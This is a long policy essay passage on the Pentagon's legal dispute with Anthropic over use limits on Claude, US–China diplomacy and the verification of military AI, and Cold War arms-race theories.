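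Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that once the company has delivered a model, it can't change it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon types into it. Lin also held that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court sided with the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply in wartime. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

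In the majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when negotiations failed. The Pentagon therefore designated the company a supply chain risk over a contract term, not its speech. Katsas also wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

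Under this ruling, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, shares that concern.

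For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but according to Defense News, Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

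While the judges deliberated, the military had trouble carrying out the ban. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest defense contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk all their Pentagon business. In August it told them to "stand by" and said they didn't have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the pause was temporary. The NSA was still using Mythos.

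### What the dispute shows about refusing

Anthropic could refuse publicly, sue, and get a court order against most of the measures within 17 days. Retired officers, former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. A Chinese lab seems very unlikely to sue the PLA over contract terms, and even less likely to win.

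But the government did much more than change suppliers. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risk of dealing with it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin struck down many of the measures, but by then every other lab had seen how much business it might lose by refusing.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to other labs. OpenAI runs its own safety software while the Pentagon uses its models, so it has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic, which can't interfere with a model after delivering it. If a supplier is risky because it can impose limits, OpenAI should worry the Pentagon more. The majority could reply that the military agreed to OpenAI's filters in advance, while a reluctance trained into the next Claude would be harder to detect. Even so, whether OpenAI avoids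 the same treatment seems to depend partly on staying on good terms with the Pentagon.

The dispute was also a narrow test, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude to the Pentagon for almost every use. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. A lab that had never sold to the Pentagon would have lost no military sales by being excluded. To make such a lab take part, the government would have needed the Defense Production Act, or something like the export controls that Michael threatened in October, and no lab has yet challenged either in court.

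### Whether the label fits

The best case for calling this an American military-civil fusion rests on what the two militaries get, regardless of who owns the companies. Xi's policy is meant to give the PLA the best civilian technology, and the Pentagon wants the same from the labs. The Pentagon's standard contract clause leaves companies little room to set their own limits. It also planned a working group of its own officials and leaders of the labs and cloud companies. In August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration told the largest labs that it would review new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. These reviews will also give officials an early look at what the models can do.

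China's system is probably less coercive from day to day than its laws suggest. Chinese companies bid for PLA work because it pays, just as American companies bid for Pentagon work. In peacetime both governments get companies' help mainly by paying for it, though both can also threaten legal compulsion.

The threats are still very different. The American threat was public, and the company beat much of it in court. OpenAI also has no internal equivalent of a party committee. American companies have moved in and out of defense work for generations without anyone needing the term "military-civil fusion" to describe it. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) recounts how Silicon Valley grew on military contracts after the Second World War, drifted away in the 1970s, came back under Reagan, left again when the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned after September 11 before pulling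 back once more.

"Fusion" also implies a plan, and the US military doesn't seem to be following one. The Air Force ordered contractors to remove a company's product and then told them to wait, while an intelligence agency in the same department depends on that company's best model.

On balance, "military-civil fusion" doesn't accurately describe American institutions, though it partly describes the result, since the Pentagon has got most of what it wanted from the labs. The label would fit better if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood and other labs gave up their limits to avoid being treated as Anthropic was. It would fit much better if a president used the Defense Production Act to override a lab's terms and the courts allowed it.

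Washington's complaint about Chinese companies still holds in a weaker form. The complaint is mainly that Beijing could make a company spy on its foreign customers or sabotage them, and the Anthropic dispute was about neither. But in 2008 Congress also let the US government compel communications companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, under procedures that a special court approves. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia therefore has some reason to be wary of both countries' companies. The strongest argument for the American ones is that they can challenge their government in independent courts.

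### Which differences matter to a Chinese planner

Unlike the buyer in Brazil, a PLA officer planning for a war over Taiwan mainly needs to know whether American forces will have frontier models when the war starts. Who owns the labs hardly matters for this, and their right to refuse matters only if enough of them use it. If each of four labs had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time. That would be more likely if the labs' employees influenced one another, but the officer could not count on it.

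Courts would offer little protection either. The D.C. Circuit cited an active military conflict when it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, and judges would probably defer to the government at least as much during a war with China.

The planner would also see that even a complete court victory for Anthropic would have left in place most of what Beijing has reason to fear. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, so it does nothing for China. Its ban on autonomous weapons might help China, but Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking.

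Two differences should interest the planner more. American disputes can disrupt the military's own work, as when the Pentagon spent months replacing Claude during a war and sent its contractors contradictory orders. They also happen largely in public. Anyone in Beijing can read Lin's order and learn which uses Anthropic prohibited and allowed, and how the Pentagon tests the model. Washington can't learn nearly as much about DeepSeek's arrangements with the PLA. If the American labs agreed on joint limits and their government accepted them, Beijing would have a better chance of checking the written terms than Washington would with a similar Chinese promise.

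## Whether lab contracts weaken American efforts to restrain military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to join. Three years later the Pentagon was demanding that its AI suppliers permit "all lawful uses", and American diplomats were refusing to sign texts much like the 2023 declaration. Critics of the labs' defense work suspect it is connected to this shift, since a country whose best AI companies work for its armed forces has more to lose from limits on military AI and may find it harder to persuade China to accept them. The change of president during those three years is another possible explanation.

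### What each government signed and how it voted

The American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy says that military AI should comply with international law, and calls for testing, oversight and appropriate human judgment. It isn't legally binding. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not.

China did sign a similar text that month in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series led by the Netherlands and South Korea. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three summits held so far. The United States and China both endorsed the first outcome document, but only the United States endorsed the second. Neither endorsed the third, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.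 That summit had 85 countries in attendance, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, with neither the United States nor China among them.

The UN General Assembly has also voted on military AI every year since 2023. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes are public. The bracketed figures in the table are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

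| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration | Wrote it | Did not join |
| February 2023 | The Hague summit document | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Autonomous weapons, UN committee vote (164–5–8) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit document | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use | Agreed | Agreed |
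| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons, UN (166–3–15) | For | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, UN (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general, UN (167–5–5) | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command, UN (118–9–44) | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit document | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

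The 2023 vote comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the 2024 vote from the official roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the countries that opposed each resolution but not those that abstained on the nuclear one. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed that resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained, since it is not among the nine opponents. The catalog entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as sponsors, probably through a clerical error, since Russia voted against the resolution.

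The United States supported a 2024 UN resolution on military AI in general but opposed the next one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its objection that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The resolution mostly asked states to hold talks. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the United States stayed away when those talks took place in Geneva in June 2026. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge, but agreed on none.

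Diplomats made a little more progress on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step toward treaty talks. That autumn, 163 states backed another General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the total doesn't show how the United States and China voted.

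In November, members of the UN's convention on conventional weapons met to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The members settled for two more years of talks about a possible accord, and Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Neither report names China among the main opponents.

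### What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

The two governments have made somewhat more progress in bilateral talks. They first discussed AI at a summit in 2023 and held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control as well. The leaders' statement was narrower, and would be consistent with a system in which AI analyzes the warning data and a president gives the order.

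Under Trump the talks stopped and then resumed. After the September 2026 state visit, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry was open to further exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

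The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks recorded this.

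If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it probably requires very little of either side. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets from Maven is still "involved". The Pentagon could comply while keeping every lab contract. Chinese spokespeople, including the defense ministry's Jiang Bin, already say that humans should lead in military uses of AI.

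Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports a more demanding proposal from Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss thinks a global convention is unrealistic for now and would like the US and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event in Beijing that the two powers should lead the rule-making.

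### How contracts could get in the way

Contract language that permits any lawful use does less damage to diplomacy than it might seem to, because if the United States ratified a treaty against some use of AI and put it into domestic law, the contracts would stop allowing that use. But nearly everything in the table is a political promise, which doesn't change the law. An "all lawful uses" contract therefore allows the Pentagon to do things that the 2023 declaration discourages, unless the government has also written the promise into its own rules.

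The Pentagon may be about to change its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said at a Senate hearing in May 2026 that policy on these weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. He might want it stricter or looser. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules that applied at signing, but a supplier without such a clause would have to accept whatever the new policy allowed.

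The contracts could also make American promises less believable. Hegseth's order that "speed wins" and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute over two limits might reasonably lead Chinese diplomats to conclude that Washington wants rules only for other countries. But Hegseth's order and the American no votes at the UN would support the same conclusion even if the Pentagon had bought all its software from traditional contractors.

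Critics also worry that defense revenue creates a new lobby against limits on military AI. Klare thinks the American no votes reflect technology executives' claims that international controls, however mild, threaten the development of advanced models. He may be right, but the objection is to rules for commercial AI, and companies would raise it even if they had no military customers. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued for a limit that the Pentagon didn't want.

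I find no comparable weakness in a simpler mechanism, dependence.

According to Fudan University, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. The US military would have lost little from a ban on AI in targeting systems in 2018. Now it would lose a tool that commanders have used in a war, and each new model that works well increases what it would have to give up. The labs supply only part of Maven, so they are only partly responsible for this change.

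### Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

A government that gives up something valuable will want proof that its rival has done the same. Cold War inspectors could count missile silos from satellites. AI gives them much less to count. Suppose the two countries agreed that no AI system may select a target for attack unless a human has reviewed the choice. To check that the Pentagon was complying, Chinese inspectors would have to get through several steps:

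1. **Agree on what the rule covers.** If a model ranks 500 possible targets and an officer approves the top 50, the two sides need to decide whether the model or the officer selected them.
2. **Find the systems.** The Pentagon may have bought the model as an office assistant, and an integrator may have connected it to targeting data later through a software interface.
3. **Test the model.** The inspectors need enough access to learn what it can do and what it refuses. The Americans will want to hide how it works, since a rival could use that knowledge to build a better one.
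4. **Confirm that the tested model is the one in use.** Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply train away its refusals after the inspectors leave.
5. **Check what people do with it.** This requires records of what the model recommended, what the officer saw and how long the review took. On a classified network, those records would also reveal American intelligence and war plans.
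6. **Rule out hidden copies.** A model is a file. Training a new one takes a large data center, which is hard to hide, but running a copy takes far less hardware.

Two of these problems are central to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals. They write that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no others. Confirming the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

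Partial inspection reassures less than one might hope. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the Pentagon is breaking the rule, and inspectors who would catch a violation 30 percent of the time find nothing. The official's estimate should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

If the inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations, a clean report would bring it down to about 0.09.

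Lab contracts make several of these steps harder, because they put the same model in a bank, a Pentagon travel office and a targeting system. If a model were built only for targeting, its presence on a military network would at least indicate that use. But canceling the contracts wouldn't separate military models from civilian ones, because the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download without a contract. American inspectors in China would face the same six steps, with less help from courts and journalists.

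Some limits can work without inspectors because neither side gains much by cheating. Both governments, for example, have their own reasons to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States even gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. They think rivals may also be able to work together on research into verifying claims about AI, as American and Soviet scientists did on verifying nuclear tests.

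### Whether the dates fit

The United States kept supporting international efforts to restrain military AI in 2024, when the first signs of any diplomatic damage from the labs' military work should have appeared. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use that January. The United States endorsed the Seoul document in September and agreed to the nuclear statement in November, the same month that Meta opened Llama to defense work and Anthropic partnered with Palantir. In December, the United States voted for both UN resolutions on military AI.

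By the next votes, in late 2025, Trump was president and four labs had Pentagon contracts. Both changes happened between the American votes, so comparing those votes can't separate the two explanations. Other countries' votes help a little. Argentina and Burundi supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but a year later Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, abstained and Burundi voted no. Neither country has a frontier lab, so governments can change their votes on this subject without one.

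The administration's stated objection to "global governance" also fits its wider politics better than it fits a procurement decision. Delegates at A Coruña also cited tension between the United States and its European allies as a reason for the low number of signatures, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and RSIS mentions fears that Washington would annex Greenland.

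The contracts explain even less of China's behavior. China abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons in 2023, before the labs had changed their policies, and again in 2024 and 2025. It declined to endorse the Seoul document two months before the Meta and Anthropic announcements. The 2026 talks made progress while the labs' military work was growing fastest.

The talks might still have produced more without the contracts. Two governments can easily agree to a dialogue, an incident channel and a vague principle while their militaries go on buying whatever they like. These successes therefore show that the contracts don't prevent agreements that barely restrict either military. Nobody has yet proposed a stricter agreement that both governments took seriously, so we don't know whether the contracts would prevent one.

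The contract terms and the diplomacy may also share a cause. Hegseth ordered the "lawful use" wording on January 9, 2026, less than four weeks before the A Coruña summit. An administration that dislikes outside limits on its military will reject them from both suppliers and foreign governments. In that case, the terms are good evidence of American policy but did little to produce it. Dependence on the labs' models is the main effect that a change of president would not undo, since a later administration that wanted limits would inherit a military used to working with the models.

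### Whether strength helps in bargaining

The contracts arguably help diplomacy, because a country rarely gives up something valuable to a rival that has nothing to trade. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks Chinese officials are interested in AI limits because they know they are behind. Supporters of this view most often cite the American deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983 as a precedent. Moscow walked out of arms talks in protest, but four years later both sides agreed to scrap all their missiles of that type.

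Around 1970 the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in putting several warheads on one missile, and it chose to keep that lead instead of negotiating a ban. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years. Because its missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, American planners spent the next decade worrying about a Soviet first strike. A lead helps in bargaining only if the leader is willing to trade it away before it disappears. Chinese labs are only months behind, so the United States has little time to bargain with its lead in AI.

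Software is also hard to trade away in arms talks. The missile deal worked partly because inspectors could watch crews destroy the missiles. If the Pentagon offered to remove frontier models from Maven, Beijing would face the verification steps described above, and the Pentagon could reinstall the models in an afternoon. The labs' work may give China a reason to negotiate, but Washington would probably have to offer something else in return, such as chips or visible limits on drones. It would also have to attend the talks, which it did not do in Geneva in June.

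### Proposals for reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest consider a more extreme situation than today's contracts, in which American AI becomes so powerful that the United States could threaten the survival of other states, or rivals believe it soon could. A frightened rival might then start a war to prevent this. By "restraint" they mean a strategy in which the United States credibly commits not to use such an advantage to destroy other states' sovereignty.

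This is hard because, in their model, an aggressive United States will keep its promise not to use its advantage only if the penalty for breaking that promise is at least as large as the gain from using the advantage. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 30, it comes out 70 ahead by breaking the promise.

A sacrifice made in advance doesn't help. If the United States gives up 30 for a gesture of goodwill whatever it does later, it ends up with −30 if it behaves well and 70 if it doesn't. An aggressive government would make the same gesture to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. This result is more pessimistic than Kydd's, in which trustworthy states can distinguish themselves by taking risks. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise does work, because both peaceful and aggressive governments would keep their word, so the rival doesn't need to learn which kind it faces.

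Patell and Guest see two further obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer, and a peaceful government may be replaced by an aggressive one, or become aggressive once it has the power. Still, they think modest measures could be enough if a rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get it and whether America would abuse it. Their nearer-term suggestions include:

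- regular diplomacy, and officials with a record of caution about using force
- respect for other states' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave
- audits whenever the government removes such a safeguard, and access to the altered model for as few people as possible
- fuller reporting to Congress on secret weapons programs that come out of AI
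- a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike, and tighter rules on covert action

Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked. It could also build weapons that physically can't fire first, or that shut down inside a rival's airspace. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. Even the milder steps could backfire, because a new rule about AI weapons may lead a rival to think the weapons are coming.

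Most of these measures are for the government to take, and the paper discusses companies mainly as a source of the problem. The Pentagon can buy strategic capabilities from them, and Patell and Guest cite the four contracts of July 2025 as a sign that it wants to. Rivals may also assume that the companies are closer to the state than they are. For example, Chinese military researchers treated even AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

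One proposal involves the labs directly, because they write the model specifications. A lab could train its models to refuse to help with an unprovoked attack on another country's sovereignty, and publish the rule for Beijing to read. The Pentagon's contract policy does its clearest damage here. Since the D.C. Circuit has accepted possible refusals as a supply-chain risk, a lab that wrote such a rule without the Pentagon's consent would risk its defense business, and perhaps more.

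The rule would be a better signal if the Pentagon consented to it, because it would then reflect government policy as well as a company's principles. But the Pentagon could still retrain the model on its own network, and Beijing could not tell which version was running there.

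## Whether companies' interests drive arms races: the Cold War record and AI labs

Companies that sell weapons tend to do better when their government is frightened. During the Cold War, many Americans suspected that contractors, laboratories and the armed services kept the nuclear arms race going to serve their own interests, and critics of the AI labs now suspect something similar. If these critics are right, American military AI could grow quickly whatever China does. The Cold War is a useful comparison because historians now know a good deal about what weapons each side had and what the other side thought it had.

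### Two explanations of the US–Soviet race

On June 25, 1967, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defenses were destabilizing. If one side could shoot down missiles, he argued, the other would build more to get through. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

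That September McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco, saying that a buildup by either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fueled the race. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints the main passages. In one, McNamara said that "realistically potential actions" could also set off a reaction, so a planner might respond to a missile he only believed the Soviets could build. That makes the theory much harder to test. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the idea a "portentous tautology" in 1974, and he had a point, because almost any purchase counts as a reaction if a state can react to things its rival merely might do.

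McNamara gave the rival explanation in the same speech. He complained of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, in which people in many places press the government to buy far more of a working weapon than it needs. He also endorsed a small missile defense, the kind of system he had warned Kosygin about, and justified it as protection against China. Morton Halperin, who had worked under McNamara, later explained the decision by bureaucratic and domestic politics. So as early as 1967, an American official was citing a Chinese threat to justify a weapon he had other reasons to approve.

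Some critics thought McNamara had missed the main cause of the arms race. A writer in The New York Review of Books complained that, despite seven years of struggling with the military bureaucracy, McNamara never mentioned the "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance of armed services and arms makers.

Scholars developed this domestic explanation in the 1970s. Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued in 1975 that the weapons each superpower built resulted largely from bargaining within its own government. Kurth (1972), in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, called one mechanism the "follow-on imperative". An aerospace production line employs thousands of skilled people. As its contract runs out, the company wants new work, the military service wants to keep a supplier it knows, and members of Congress want to keep the jobs. The government therefore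 tends to order a successor to what the line was making, even if the rival has done nothing new.

Domestic interests and reactions to a rival can both drive an arms race, as Evangelista shows in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988). In the United States, the push for new weapons usually came from domestic interests, starting with scientists and officers who saw a technical opportunity and looked for support. In the Soviet Union, where designers had less freedom, it usually came from leaders reacting to something the Americans had done. Mary Kaldor's *The Weapons Succession Process* (1986) also traces the difference to suppliers, and calls peacetime weapons development "baroque" in the West and "conservative" in the Soviet Union.

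### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. Intelligence analysts had little hard evidence and disagreed widely. A May 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, lists the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers that each agency had forecast the year before.

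| Forecaster | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 new information, much of it from the first spy satellites, led to a "sharp downward revision" of the estimate, to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Even that was probably too high, since a later official estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, says the Soviets deployed their first-generation ICBM on only four launchers. The Air Force forecast was 50 times that number, the CIA's almost 40 times and the Army and Navy's about 12 times. The Soviets did reach the 200 launchers that the Army and Navy had forecast for mid-1963, but about a year late.

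The Air Force made the largest error in forecasting the Soviet ICBM force, and it had the most to gain because it owned the bombers and land-based missiles that would answer that force. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the CIA, which bought no missiles, made a forecast much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's, so interest can't be the whole explanation. Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production would have misled disinterested analysts too. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the agencies' estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, and attributes the scare to the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight, though the CIA was defending its own record.

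Politicians gained as well. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that the scare suited the Democrats who wanted to be president in 1960, and that John F. Kennedy consistently got the trend wrong. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. Boeing and Lockheed got large orders for Minuteman and Polaris missiles, but that alone doesn't show that they created the fear, because they would have profited just as much from an honest mistake.

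The correction did not stop the buildup. In December 1962, over a year after the new estimate, McNamara told Kennedy in private that the right policy on strategic forces was to work out the requirement, then "double it and buy it". In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on Polaris submarines. He admitted that the American lead was larger than he had planned or needed, and explained that in 1961 nobody could be sure how many missiles the Soviets would build. That explanation may reflect sensible caution, or it may have been an excuse for programs that were hard to stop by then, and the numbers are consistent with both.

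### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) can strike several places at once. The United States first flight-tested such missiles in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

The number of American missiles hardly changed. The Air Force put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, and the Navy put about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles, which replaced Polaris on 31 of its 41 submarines. If the remaining 450 Minuteman and 160 Polaris missiles could each attack one target, the total went from 1,656 targets to

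450 + (550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 160 = 7,220.

Technical momentum explains why this option was available so early. Engineers had already built upper stages that released several satellites into different orbits, and a MIRV works in much the same way. A small rocket stage carrying the warheads turns, releases one, adjusts its course and releases the next. But many technically possible weapons are never built, so technical momentum can't explain why the government bought thousands of warheads.

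The military services' interests explain more of that. McNamara had held the Air Force to 1,000 Minutemen, far fewer than it wanted, and extra warheads let it cover more targets from the same silos. The Navy got Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. Lockheed built both of the Navy's missiles, and Boeing worked on each version of Minuteman, which fits Kurth's follow-on imperative. McNamara also had an interest in extra warheads because they were cheaper than the additional missiles the Air Force kept requesting.

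Americans also faced a real Soviet threat, or at least had reason to fear one. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) predicted that missile defense might become the largest new Soviet military program of the next few years. One interceptor can stop one warhead, so the cheapest way to beat a large defense is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. American analysts also suspected that a chain of Soviet air-defense sites could shoot down missiles, but the sites turned out to be for use against aircraft.

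The large Soviet missile defense never appeared. Moscow had 64 interceptors, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to 200. Even if every interceptor worked, 200 could have stopped only about 12 percent of the 1,656 American missiles with one warhead each. If Soviet defenses had been the main reason for MIRVs, the treaty should have ended the program or at least cut it back, but the Pentagon went on installing MIRVs for years.

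By then, supporters of the program argued that the treaty might collapse, and pointed out that the Soviet Union now had around 1,500 ICBMs to America's 1,054. These were respectable arguments, but they were not the original ones, and the domestic explanation predicts that supporters will keep finding new justifications for a weapon after the first no longer holds. The Soviet threat seems to explain the start of the American program better than its size. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), argues that the later American fear of a Soviet first strike was also unfounded.

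### The case against blaming contractors

The missile gap is the most famous forecasting error of the Cold War, but it may not be typical. Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's yearly forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed and found that the forecasts were usually too low. In the 1963 intelligence estimate, for example, analysts found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in the number of intercontinental weapons, but within a decade the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States.

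A former Eisenhower aide disputed this in The New York Review of Books, writing that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated "worst case" and that the experts had usually overestimated it. The two sides were partly measuring different things. A forecast can be too low on the number of missile launchers and too high on what the missiles can do, and a worst-case estimate is harder to exceed than a median one. They also looked at different years, and the missile gap belongs to the 1950s. The record suggests that analysts made large errors in both directions, which is evidence against the view that the Pentagon always inflates threats.

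It counts less against the idea that Moscow reacted. The 1963 analysts may have been right about Soviet plans at the time but failed to foresee how Soviet leaders would respond to a thousand Minuteman missiles and the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, took the gloomier view that the Soviets built up whether the United States was building up or slowing down.

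The strategist Colin Gray doubted that "arms race" was a useful concept. In a 1982 essay reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Gray pointed out that states that expect they might fight each other will naturally try to keep a favorable balance of power. He thought arms races might be mostly an invention of polemicists and of social scientists looking for a general theory. This is a fair warning about the label, but it doesn't explain why a state buys more arms than a favorable balance requires.

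Other scholars have asked whether contractors had as much influence as the domestic explanation requires. Eugene Gholz (2000) studied Curtiss-Wright, once the second-largest manufacturer in the United States and a leading defense contractor. If contractors steered procurement, a company that large should have been able to get enough orders to survive as a major supplier, but it collapsed. Gholz concludes that the military bureaucracy and its view of strategy best explain the pattern of Cold War buying. *The Many Lines of Defense* reaches a related conclusion, describing defense acquisition in general as a shifting balance between companies, military services and legislators rather than the work of one unified complex.

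*The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, supports both sides. The government avoided pushing prices down too far because it could not easily replace a bankrupt supplier, which gave companies some protection. But a few boards of senior generals made the Air Force's buying decisions. Most of these generals owed their promotions to their experience with big bombers and their belief in them, so they would have wanted bombers whichever company made them.

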